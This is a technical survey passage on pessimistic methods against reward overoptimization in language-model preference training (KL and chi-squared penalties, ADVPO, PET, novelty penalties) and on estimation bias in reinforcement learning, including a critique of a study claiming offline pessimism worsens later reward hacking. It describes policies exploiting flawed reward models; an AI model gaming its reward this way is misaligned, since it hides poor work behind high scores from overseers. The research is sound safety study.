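### Distance from the reference model

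As Lambert notes, most implementations in 2026 still rely on the KL penalty. It subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from a response's reward, so a response that training has made a thousand times more likely loses 6.9β, and one made a million times more likely loses 13.8β. A good unusual response loses as much as a bad one whose probability has risen by the same factor.

The KL penalty is a form of pessimism that grows with distance from the reference model, on the assumption that the reward model is less reliable there. But the penalty only compares two language models and uses no information about the reward model or its training data, so it can be too small where the reward model is unreliable. If the reference model writes some response once in a million attempts, 10,000 preference pairs sampled from it have only a 2% chance of including that response. With β = 0.05, training can still make the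 response a million times more likely, and the penalty would subtract just 0.69 from its reward.

The penalty can also be too strict, because a policy may move far from the reference model by changing its style in ways that the reward model scores accurately. BSPO's results suggested that distance from the reference model is a poor predictor of the reward model's error.

### Why the data need to cover only a good policy

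Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out a penalty based on the preference data. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. From n comparisons, they estimate the weights and a confidence region that very probably contains the true ones. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest average reward that any weights in this region would give it:

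pessimistic value = φ · θ̂ − f √( φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ )

Here θ̂ is the vector of estimated weights, and φ is the policy's average features, measured from a chosen reference point. The matrix Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each feature, and f shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The deduction is large when a policy depends on features that rarely differed between the compared responses.

If the confidence region does contain the true weights, choosing the policy with the highest pessimistic value limits the possible loss:

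1. The chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value.
2. Its pessimistic value is at least that of any good policy, because it was the highest.
3. A good policy's pessimistic value is below its true value by at most twice its own deduction.

The loss relative to a good policy is therefore at most twice that policy's deduction, which is small if the data cover the policy well. The data need not cover bad policies, because uncertainty only lowers their pessimistic values. Ordinary maximisation may choose a badly overrated policy, so its guarantee requires data that cover every policy training might reach.

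For any number of comparisons n above one, Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-action problem in which maximising the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

This guarantee does not protect good responses that the data don't cover. Suppose a familiar answer has an estimated reward of 2 and a deduction of 0.2, while an unusual one has an estimate of 3 and a deduction of 2.5. The pessimistic values are 1.8 and 0.5, so the method picks the familiar answer. If both estimates were correct, that choice earns one point less reward than the unusual answer would have.

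The theorem also requires fixed features, whereas developers usually train the whole reward model. Zhu and colleagues tested the theorem only on simulated data. Like the other guarantees below for learning from preferences, it does not protect against a bias that the labellers share.

### A chi-squared penalty

Zhu and colleagues thought that their analysis also gave a reason for penalties that keep the policy near the original model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, showed that the KL penalty is too weak to provide the same guarantee. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is ε, its average error on another policy's responses can be as large as ε√C, where C is the average of π/π_ref over that policy's responses. This coverage coefficient equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence as Huang and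 colleagues define it. CQL's pessimism grows with the same kind of divergence.

Each row below describes a policy that always gives one particular response, with ε = 0.1.

| Response's probability under the reference model | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 10 |

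Between the first row and the last, the KL divergence grows fourfold, while the largest possible error grows about thirtyfold. The actual error may be much smaller, because a reward model can generalise well to rare responses.

A chi-squared penalty subtracts β · π/π_ref from the reward, without the logarithm. The method of Huang and colleagues, χPO, adds this to DPO by changing the reward that the policy implies from β log(π/π_ref) to

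β [ π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) ]

One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose the reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives two rare responses with probability 1/2,000 each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. All other responses are worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that 1,000 preference pairs include neither rare response, and the reward model may then rate the worthless one as excellent.

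With β = 0.05, a policy with only a KL penalty then gives the worthless response 96% of the time. The χPO policy gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe response 99% of the time. But if the reward model's estimate had been correct, χPO would also give the excellent response only 0.5% of the time. If correct and incorrect estimates are equally likely, both policies get an average reward of about 0.5, so pessimism here avoids the bad outcome without raising the average.

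A larger β also makes the KL penalty more effective. At β = 0.15, the KL-penalized policy would give the safe response 94% of the time even after a wrong guess. But Huang and colleagues proved that no value of β lets DPO match χPO in harder versions of the problem.

#### Guarantee and experiment

χPO is guaranteed to compete with any policy that has a low coverage coefficient. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, that the implied rewards are bounded, and that the network can represent the best policy under the penalty. Getting the best rate also requires choosing β to suit the coverage of the policy being matched, and a developer does not know that coverage. PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, does not require knowing the distribution that produced the data, but it uses an ensemble. Huang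 and colleagues proved that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model wrote summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared them with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
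| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At DPO's usual setting (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. The chi-squared penalty made training much more tolerant of bad settings but did not clearly improve the best result. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which uses the same two penalties, helps explain this by noting that the two divergences stay close when a policy cannot move far from the reference model.

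#### Adding a supervised loss

Another way to make DPO pessimistic is to train the policy on a reward chosen to fit the preference data while giving the policy a low score relative to the reference model. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy minimises the DPO loss plus a supervised loss. The supervised loss raises the probability of responses like those in the data, and so lowers the probability of all others, including good responses missing from the data.

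The published guarantees for this approach require a convex set of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. The policies that a language model with a fixed number of weights can represent do not form a convex set. Huang and colleagues proved that the guarantees can fail without convexity.

### ADVPO

In 2024, Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, applied a penalty much like Zhu's to an ordinary neural reward model. Such a model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the last-layer embedding e, and multiplies it by a set of weights to get the score. The uncertainty of that score is

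U = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

where M adds up the embeddings' products e eᵀ over all the preference data, plus a small constant, and b sets the size of the confidence region. For example, suppose the data contain 100 responses whose embeddings point in one direction and a single response that points in another, each with length 1. If the constant is 1, a new response in the rare direction has about seven times the uncertainty of one in the common direction. Because M can be computed in advance, this takes far less work than running several reward models.

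ADVPO trains the policy against a single set of weights instead of subtracting U from each response's reward. These are the weights within the confidence region that give the policy the lowest average reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. The resulting deduction depends on the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of the reference responses. ADVPO also keeps the KL penalty.

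This penalises unusual responses less than a separate penalty on each would. If half of the policy's responses differ from the data in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the average does not move and neither half is penalised. A good unusual response loses reward only if it differs from the data in the same direction as the policy's average. Zhang and colleagues proved that their objective is less conservative than penalising each response by its own uncertainty.

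The bound on the reward error assumes an infinitely wide network and includes a constant that the uncertainty measure omits. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The paper's earlier version, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), reports that the measured uncertainty generally rose as proxy and gold reward diverged, and that it tracked the divergence better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. This supports the measure in practice, although the infinite-width theorem does not explain why it worked. Human-assisted comparisons also favoured ADVPO over ordinary PPO and earlier methods that penalise uncertainty.

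### PET

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, changed the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary trained reward model and repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, sample 64 responses and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Compare its score with that of a response from the reference policy.
3. Adjust the reward model to shrink this gap while still predicting the human preferences in the data.

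The second goal in the last step limits the pessimism. The reward model learns how far it can lower the winning responses' scores without contradicting the data, so PET does not subtract a fixed amount. A good unusual response keeps its score if it shares features with responses that people preferred, since lowering it would make those preferences harder to predict. If no comparison in the data provides evidence about a response, the reward model can lower its score without making any preference harder to predict.

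Xu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models, with and without a KL penalty. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each summary with one written by a person.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
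|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained on PET did not. The PET policy reached a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy and still wrote summaries as good as those of a policy that had barely changed. This is strong evidence that a large KL divergence alone does not make a policy bad. Adding the KL penalty to PET lowered its win rate by almost 5 points, probably because the two kinds of pessimism together excluded good policies.

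PET's best result is 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, and the paper gives no margins of error, so on this task PET replaced the KL penalty without clearly beating it. Its advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The score there is the probability of positive sentiment according to the same model that labelled the data.

| Method | Summaries, win rate | Film reviews, score |
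|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2 | 91.8 |
| DPO | 38.8 | 95.0 |
| RPO (DPO with a supervised loss) | 34.0 | 93.5 |
| χPO | 39.2 | 92.8 |
| PET, then PPO without KL penalty | 40.8 | 98.3 |

The film-review score measures only positive tone, so the reviews could have become worse in other ways without lowering it. Neither the supervised loss nor the chi-squared penalty gave a clear gain over DPO.

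PET also raised the win rate in best-of-n sampling with 64 responses, from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model to 39.2%. The ordinary model's win rate rose from 28.4% with 16 responses to 34.2% with 128, so it had not begun to overoptimize. PET therefore seems to have improved the ranking of responses in general, as well as preventing collapse.

The theorem for PET applies only to best-of-n policies. It shows that the method can compete with any best-of-n policy that the data cover well, if the network can represent the true reward and training finds the exact solution. It therefore gives no guarantee for the most striking experiment, which uses PPO without a KL penalty.

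### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar responses directly. Their method reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a reinforcement learner for reaching states it cannot yet predict. It takes the features T that a frozen reward model computes partway through scoring a response. It then trains a small second network P to reproduce those features on the language model's ordinary responses, with no labels. The score for choosing among n responses is

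score = r − λ ‖P − T‖²

The squared error measures how novel a response is, because P should reproduce the features well only for responses like those it was trained on. This takes about as much extra computation as scoring the response again.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained P only on responses to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on the harder MATH-500 problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy at the best number of responses, then at 512.

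| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus novelty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Lowest novelty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, picking the most typical response worked best, and the reward model added nothing useful. The results on those two sets therefore show that typical responses were more often correct, but not that the method identified where the reward model was wrong.

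Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions offer only a few options, so 1.7% is far below chance. The reward model may have given higher scores to answers that the grader could not parse.

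Which responses count as unfamiliar depends heavily on the features P is trained to reproduce. On GSM8K with 512 responses, accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with a random network's features at the same penalty weight. A larger P reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but usually selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because it also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses well.

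Caution heavily penalizes unusual responses, even good ones. Its penalty depends only on novelty, so a correct solution reached by an unexpected route loses as much reward as an equally unfamiliar wrong one. At the penalty weight that worked best on GSM8K, one standard deviation of extra novelty appears to cancel about four standard deviations of reward. Yu and colleagues nevertheless argue that earlier methods, which apply a chi-squared penalty to the whole distribution of selected responses, are more conservative than caution because they treat all unfamiliar responses alike.

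In the paper's theorem, caution beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows as √log n. The theorem assumes that responses are normally distributed, that both the true and the learned reward are linear, and that the learned reward is wrong only about features outside a small familiar set. Under these assumptions, ordinary best-of-n would keep improving as n grows, only more slowly, so the theorem does not reproduce the fall in accuracy seen in the experiments. The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar features never make a response better, which excludes the good but unusual responses that caution would reject.

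## When does pessimism help, and when does it only slow learning?

Pessimism improves a policy when it lowers the scores of overrated responses more than those of good ones. If it lowers every score in the same way, it changes nothing or only slows training. If it lowers the scores of good responses that the policy has rarely sampled, the policy may never learn to produce them. In robot control experiments, the same correction has improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

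### What a penalty can change

If a developer subtracts 5 from the reward of every response to a prompt, GRPO's advantages stay the same, because it compares each reward with the group's average, which also falls by 5. PPO's advantages return to their old values once its critic learns to predict the lower rewards. The best policy under a KL penalty doesn't change either. It gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), and subtracting 5 from r multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

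Halving all the differences between rewards also has little effect. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also halves, so the advantages again stay the same. Without that division, the objective becomes ½E[r] − β KL, which is half of E[r] − 2β KL. Doubling the KL coefficient β and leaving the rewards unchanged would therefore give the same best policy.

A penalty changes which responses win only if it is larger for some responses than for others. The table shows the average reward that an ensemble of reward models gives each of four responses, before and after subtracting the standard deviation of that response's scores.

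| Response | Average reward | Deviation | Reward after penalty | GRPO advantage before | GRPO advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +1.34 | +0.51 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.45 | +1.18 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.52 |

The penalty makes training favour B instead of A. If A's deviation were also 0.1, the penalty would change neither the order nor any of the four advantages. The new order is better only if the models' scores for A differ because some are too high. If A's true value is 0.9, the penalty makes training worse.

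Even uniform pessimism can teach a model to write less when the critic is bootstrapped and responses differ in length. Lowering the next state's value by 0.01 in every target has the same effect as subtracting 0.01 from the reward for each further token, so a response that is 100 tokens longer is valued one point lower.

### Fresh data and fixed data

A learner tries the actions it overrates, so fresh data correct those overestimates. But if an underestimate keeps it from trying an action, it collects no data that would correct the error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless calls underestimation the less dangerous error, because it may only slow improvement.

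Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, studied this trade-off in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, that give random rewards. From some initial recorded results for each arm, the learner can calculate a range extending √(log(K/δ)/(2n)) on either side of the arm's average reward, where K is the number of arms, n is the number of results for that arm and δ is a small probability of error. An optimistic rule, UCB, chooses the arm with the highest upper bound, while a pessimistic rule, LCB, chooses the one with the highest lower bound.

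For example, arm A has averaged 0.6 over 100 results and arm B has averaged 0.8 over four. With δ = 0.05, the range is 0.46 to 0.74 for A and 0.12 to 1.48 for B. LCB chooses A. Each new result narrows A's range and tends to raise its lower bound, while B's lower bound stays at 0.12, so LCB will probably never try B again. UCB tries B until B's upper bound falls below A's.

A is the safer option if the learner has only one choice left, but if it has 10,000 left, trying B a few dozen times uses a small fraction of them and may reveal a better arm. Sentenac and colleagues therefore recommend pessimism when the learner will be used briefly and a gradual shift toward optimism when it will be used for longer. They designed an algorithm that makes this shift and proved that it performs nearly as well as the better of the two rules at any point.

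With fixed data, the learner never gets those further attempts. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved that the loss from choosing the option with the highest estimate is at most the sum of two quantities:

- the smallest value, over all options, of how far an option falls short of the best plus how much the estimate underrates it
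- the largest overestimate of any option.

The first is small if the learner scores at least one good option fairly, but the second is small only if the learner doesn't overrate any option by much. Buckman and colleagues add that bad policies greatly outnumber good ones in most real tasks, so a badly overrated policy is usually a bad one. The same is presumably true of text, since most sequences of tokens are nonsense.

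Buckman and colleagues then analysed a penalty proportional to uncertainty, with a strength α between 0 and 1. If the best policy's value has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the most uncertain policy's has 2, the worst-case loss is 0.1(1 + α) + 2(1 − α). This falls from 2.1 without pessimism to 0.2 with full pessimism. Worst-case loss is always lowest with full pessimism, but they say that the best strength in general lies between the extremes.

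Their analysis also separates penalties on uncertainty from penalties on distance from the data. With unlimited data, uncertainty disappears and the learner can find the best policy. A penalty on distance remains however much data there is, so it may still exclude the best policy. The KL penalty in language model training is a penalty on distance, so more preference data does not weaken it unless the developer also lowers β.

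Pessimism is not better by every standard, even with fixed data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules for bandits are all minimax optimal, meaning that no rule has a lower worst-case loss. Pessimism does better only under a weighted criterion that accounts for how hard it is to predict the best option's value. Sentenac and colleagues explain that this criterion favours pessimism when a nearly optimal policy produced the data. Preference data from a capable language model may be closer to that case than data from a weak one.

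### How underestimation can stall learning

*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state example in which a correction for overestimation traps the learner. In state 1, both actions earn a reward of 1 and keep the learner there, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the state is worth 100. In state 0, the learner can stay and earn 1.1, or earn 1 and move to state 1. Staying in state 0 forever is worth 110. Every update adds a random error between −1 and 1 to each value estimate.

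Suppose the current estimate for state 0 is 100.16.

1. The target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and the target for leaving is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.
2. The difference of 0.26 is small compared with the errors, so the first critic prefers staying only 62% of the time.
3. The second critic scores that choice without bias, so the new estimate averages 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100 = 100.16.

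The estimate is self-perpetuating. It is correct for a policy that leaves 38% of the time, but it is far below the best policy's value and makes the two actions look almost equal.

Lucky errors can eventually free the learner, but only slowly. Nearly a third of 1,000 simulated runs of double Q-learning had not found the best policy after 200,000 updates. When Ren and colleagues stopped the estimate from falling below 100.5, just above the value where it had been stuck, the runs escaped. They also showed that clipped double Q-learning can stall in a slightly modified example. On Atari games, adding a lower bound from a second, cautious estimator improved both methods in most cases.

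Removing the correction would not help in this example. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over two actions of equal value in state 1, which adds a third of a point at every update and accumulates to an overestimate of about 33. Leaving state 0 then looks nearly as good as staying. The learner settles on staying about 60% of the time, and there is no better fixed point for it to reach.

*Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (Saglam, Duran and colleagues, 2021) compared TD3's value estimates with actual returns over a million training steps in simulated robot control. The critics overestimated at first and underestimated later. The underestimation kept growing on the Ant task but levelled off on Humanoid.

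Their analysis explains why the minimum can overcorrect. If both critics overestimate by ε on average and their errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the lower estimate has an average error of

ε − σ √((1 − ρ)/π)

Taking the minimum of two critics, as TD3 does, lowers the value estimate by an amount that depends on how noisy the critics are, not on how much they overestimate. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average reduction is 0.56σ, so an overestimate of 0.2σ becomes an underestimate of 0.36σ. Saglam and colleagues trained three critics and used min(max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃), which subtracts half as much under the same assumptions. They report that this improved on TD3 across 12 tasks.

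*Mitigating Estimation Errors by Twin TD-Regularized Actor and Critic* (Zhong, Wu and Si, 2023) points out that underestimation is harder to correct when rewards are sparse or noisy, because the learner gets little feedback that could raise its estimates. This is a concern in language model fine-tuning, where a response usually receives a single score at the end.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

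A policy trained to maximise a pessimistic estimate tends to avoid uncertain actions, including good ones. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) calls this pessimistic underexploration and trains two policies to make actions more varied. An earlier method, Optimistic Actor-Critic, chooses actions using an upper bound on their value but trains its critics on a lower bound. It can therefore explore uncertain actions without passing overestimates of their value into later targets.

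*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) introduces TOP, a method that adjusts its level of pessimism during training. TOP estimates value as the average of two critics plus b times the spread between them. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm sets b to −1, which is pessimistic, or to 0, which gives the plain average. Moskovitz and colleagues count the average as optimistic because it still tends to overestimate. After the episode, the bandit learns from the change in return from the previous episode.

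With a fixed setting, the optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic version on Hopper, as the TD3 ablations would suggest. TOP matched the better version on each. The best setting also seemed to change during training. On Ant, TOP became more pessimistic until about halfway through and then more optimistic.

The next table separates the effect of adjusting b from that of TOP's distributional critics, which predict a range of possible returns. It gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps.

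| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,566 | 3,390 | 4,412 | 4,242 |
| TD3 with adjustable pessimism | 12,477 | 3,458 | 4,832 | 6,096 |
| TD3 with distributional critics | 11,170 | 3,392 | 4,560 | 5,642 |
| TOP (both changes) | 13,144 | 3,688 | 5,111 | 6,336 |

Adjusting the pessimism alone raised the score by 30% on HalfCheetah and 44% on Ant, but by only 2% on Hopper, where constant pessimism already worked well.

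*Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) introduces GPL, a method that adjusts the penalty to remove the bias. GPL subtracts a multiple of the average difference between critics from their mean estimate. With two critics, a multiple of 0.5 gives their minimum. GPL raises the multiple when the targets seem too high and lowers it when they seem too low. It judges this by comparing the targets, which use the current policy's actions, with the critics' estimates for stored actions. It assumes those estimates are right on average.

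Cetin and Celiktutan measured the bias in ten runs of two simple variants of SAC and found that it varied between tasks, stages of training and even random seeds. They concluded that no fixed penalty could be right throughout. Their method, GPL, instead learns the penalty during training. With GPL, SAC reached a score of 5,000 on Humanoid in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than without it.

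Neither method would transfer easily to a learned reward model. TOP's bandit learns from the return, and the only return available during training would be the proxy reward. The bandit would therefore favour whichever degree of optimism or pessimism raised the proxy fastest, even if the policy was hacking it. GPL checks estimates against bootstrapped targets, which a reward model that scores whole responses does not have.

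### Changing the network instead

The most extensive comparison suggests that a critic's architecture can matter more than its pessimism. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 simulated tasks. Some versions corrected for overestimation with clipped double Q-learning, TOP or GPL. Others used general techniques for training neural networks, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a standard scale, or periodically resetting the network's weights. Many combined the two.

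Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. In agents that already used general techniques such as layer normalisation, adding a correction often lowered returns. Clipped double Q-learning improved performance on simulated locomotion tasks but substantially hurt it on robot-arm manipulation tasks. TOP did well on locomotion, while GPL was the least reliable correction on both kinds of task, contrary to the results in its own paper.

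Overestimation still correlated more strongly with poor returns than any other measure Nauman and colleagues tracked, except on two very difficult tasks with a simulated dog. Their results are therefore evidence against lowering the estimates as a remedy, but not against the view that overestimation is harmful. Layer normalisation was not a universal remedy either, as it did poorly on the robot-arm tasks.

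Language models already have normalisation in every layer, which may give critics built from them some protection against overestimation. This could be one reason why AsyPPO did better with the average of two critics than with their minimum.

Later work in control is divided on whether pessimism helps. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) cites Nauman and colleagues' result as evidence that pessimistic Q-learning is unnecessary. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaced the minimum of SAC's two critics with their average or maximum. Small policy networks often improved, and sometimes outperformed a full-sized policy trained with the minimum.

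By contrast, *ADDQ* (2025) found that clipped double Q-learning performed much better than both single and double critics on simulated bodies. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) tested a version of SAC with a finite set of actions, which is closer to choosing tokens, and found that taking the minimum did no harm. The effect evidently depends on the task and the network, so a result from one simulated body is weak evidence about a language model.

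### Does offline pessimism increase later hacking?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that pessimism in one stage of language model training makes reward hacking worse in the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, the strength of the pull toward the reference model. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems to maximize the average score of three reward models, and compared that score with the share of correct answers.

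| β | Reported damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Their explanation is that a high β narrows the range of responses, the reward models disagree more about responses in this range, and further training exploits the disagreement.

The evidence for the trend is weak, since it consists of only one damage figure for each of three values of β. Three unrelated numbers will be in increasing order one time in six, so the order alone cannot justify the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level.

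The measurements also do not support the explanation. The three policies had almost the same entropy after DPO, between 0.81 and 0.82. The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix leads to the opposite conclusion. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have implied rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy chooses the better one 96% of the time at β = 0.31 but only 60% of the time at β = 2.38, so its entropy is higher at the larger β.

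The measure of damage is also unreliable. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, adding a tiny constant to each divisor to avoid dividing by zero. They then subtract the true-reward ratio from the proxy ratio and add up the positive differences over training. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached −3 million. This could happen if the first batch had no correct answers and a later one had about 36%, because the true reward would then be divided by the tiny constant alone. Negative differences count as zero damage, so this run may have scored low on damage only because of an unlucky first batch.

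Finally, the second-stage penalty for a given amount of movement from the starting policy is proportional to β, so the three runs differed in how they trained against the reward models as well as in their starting policies. A clearer test would use the same second stage for every run, repeat each run with several seeds and report accuracy directly. Until then, the claim that offline pessimism increases later hacking is still a hypothesis.

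### Better or only slower?

A pessimistic method can look better only because it has moved less far from the initial policy. Suppose gold reward is d(1 − 0.4 log d), the form Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Ordinary training increases d by 2 every 1,000 steps, and a slowed version increases it by 1. A third method moves at the ordinary speed but has a more reliable reward, so its coefficient is 0.3 instead of 0.4.

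| Steps | Ordinary | Slowed | More reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 2,000 | 1.78 | 1.45 | 2.34 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 1.78 | 3.09 |
| Highest up to step 5,000 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 3.09 |

After 5,000 steps, the slowed version has more than twice the gold reward of ordinary training. But both follow the same curve, with the same peak, so stopping ordinary training at about 2,200 steps would have given the same result sooner. The third method does better at every distance and has a higher peak.

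A fair test therefore compares gold reward at equal KL divergence and at each method's highest point. The baseline should include:

- ordinary training with a lower learning rate
- ordinary training stopped when gold reward on a separate set of prompts begins to fall
- ordinary training with a KL penalty tuned as carefully as the pessimistic method's own settings.

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence is not enough by itself, since PET's policy moved very far from its reference model and still wrote good summaries. A method can also be useful without reaching a higher peak quality. Developers rarely have a gold reward they can use to decide when to stop training, so a method whose quality stays level after its peak is safer than one whose quality collapses.

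A further control would shuffle the penalties among the responses to each prompt. If the shuffled version works just as well, the benefit does not come from identifying overrated responses.

*Pessimism's Paradox* includes none of these controls, but several of the language model studies discussed earlier include at least one.

| Study | Comparison | Advantage of the pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
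| Coste and colleagues | One reward model with several KL weights | Higher gold reward |
| Dai and colleagues (BSPO) | PPO at similar KL divergence | Gold reward still rising where PPO's was falling |
| Barla and colleagues (PEPO) | Other pessimistic forms of DPO, each at its best point | 4 to 5 points |
| Yu and colleagues (caution) | Ordinary best-of-n at its best number of responses | 1 to 3 points |
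| Huang and colleagues (χPO) | DPO at its best setting | Less than 1 point, within the margin of error |
| Xu and colleagues (PET) | Ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, on summaries | Less than 1 point, with no margin of error given |

The first two rows are the best evidence that pessimism can do more than slow training, although both rely on synthetic gold rewards. In the other rows, pessimism's advantages are much smaller than when the baseline collapses.

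Comparing runs at equal KL divergence or at their peaks also helps show whether pessimism does more than a lower learning rate would, because a lower rate mostly moves the policy more slowly along a similar curve. But a lower rate can also make updates less noisy, which can change the curve, so it is worth testing directly.

### Conditions for a benefit

During online training, new responses keep correcting PPO's critic but not a frozen reward model, so the argument for pessimism with fixed data still applies to the reward model. If people keep labelling the policy's latest responses, the new labels can correct the reward model's overestimates too. Pessimism should then weaken over time, because otherwise the policy will stop producing the unusual responses whose labels would be most informative.

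For pessimism to help, the errors must also come with something the penalty can measure, such as disagreement between reward models when they make different errors, or unfamiliar text when they share errors outside the training data.

When the reward is exact, a penalty can do harm because there is no overestimate to remove. Suppose only one of eight responses solves a problem, and its approach is so unusual that a novelty penalty lowers its reward from 1 to -0.2. If the other seven responses are familiar and keep their reward of 0, GRPO will make the only correct response less likely.
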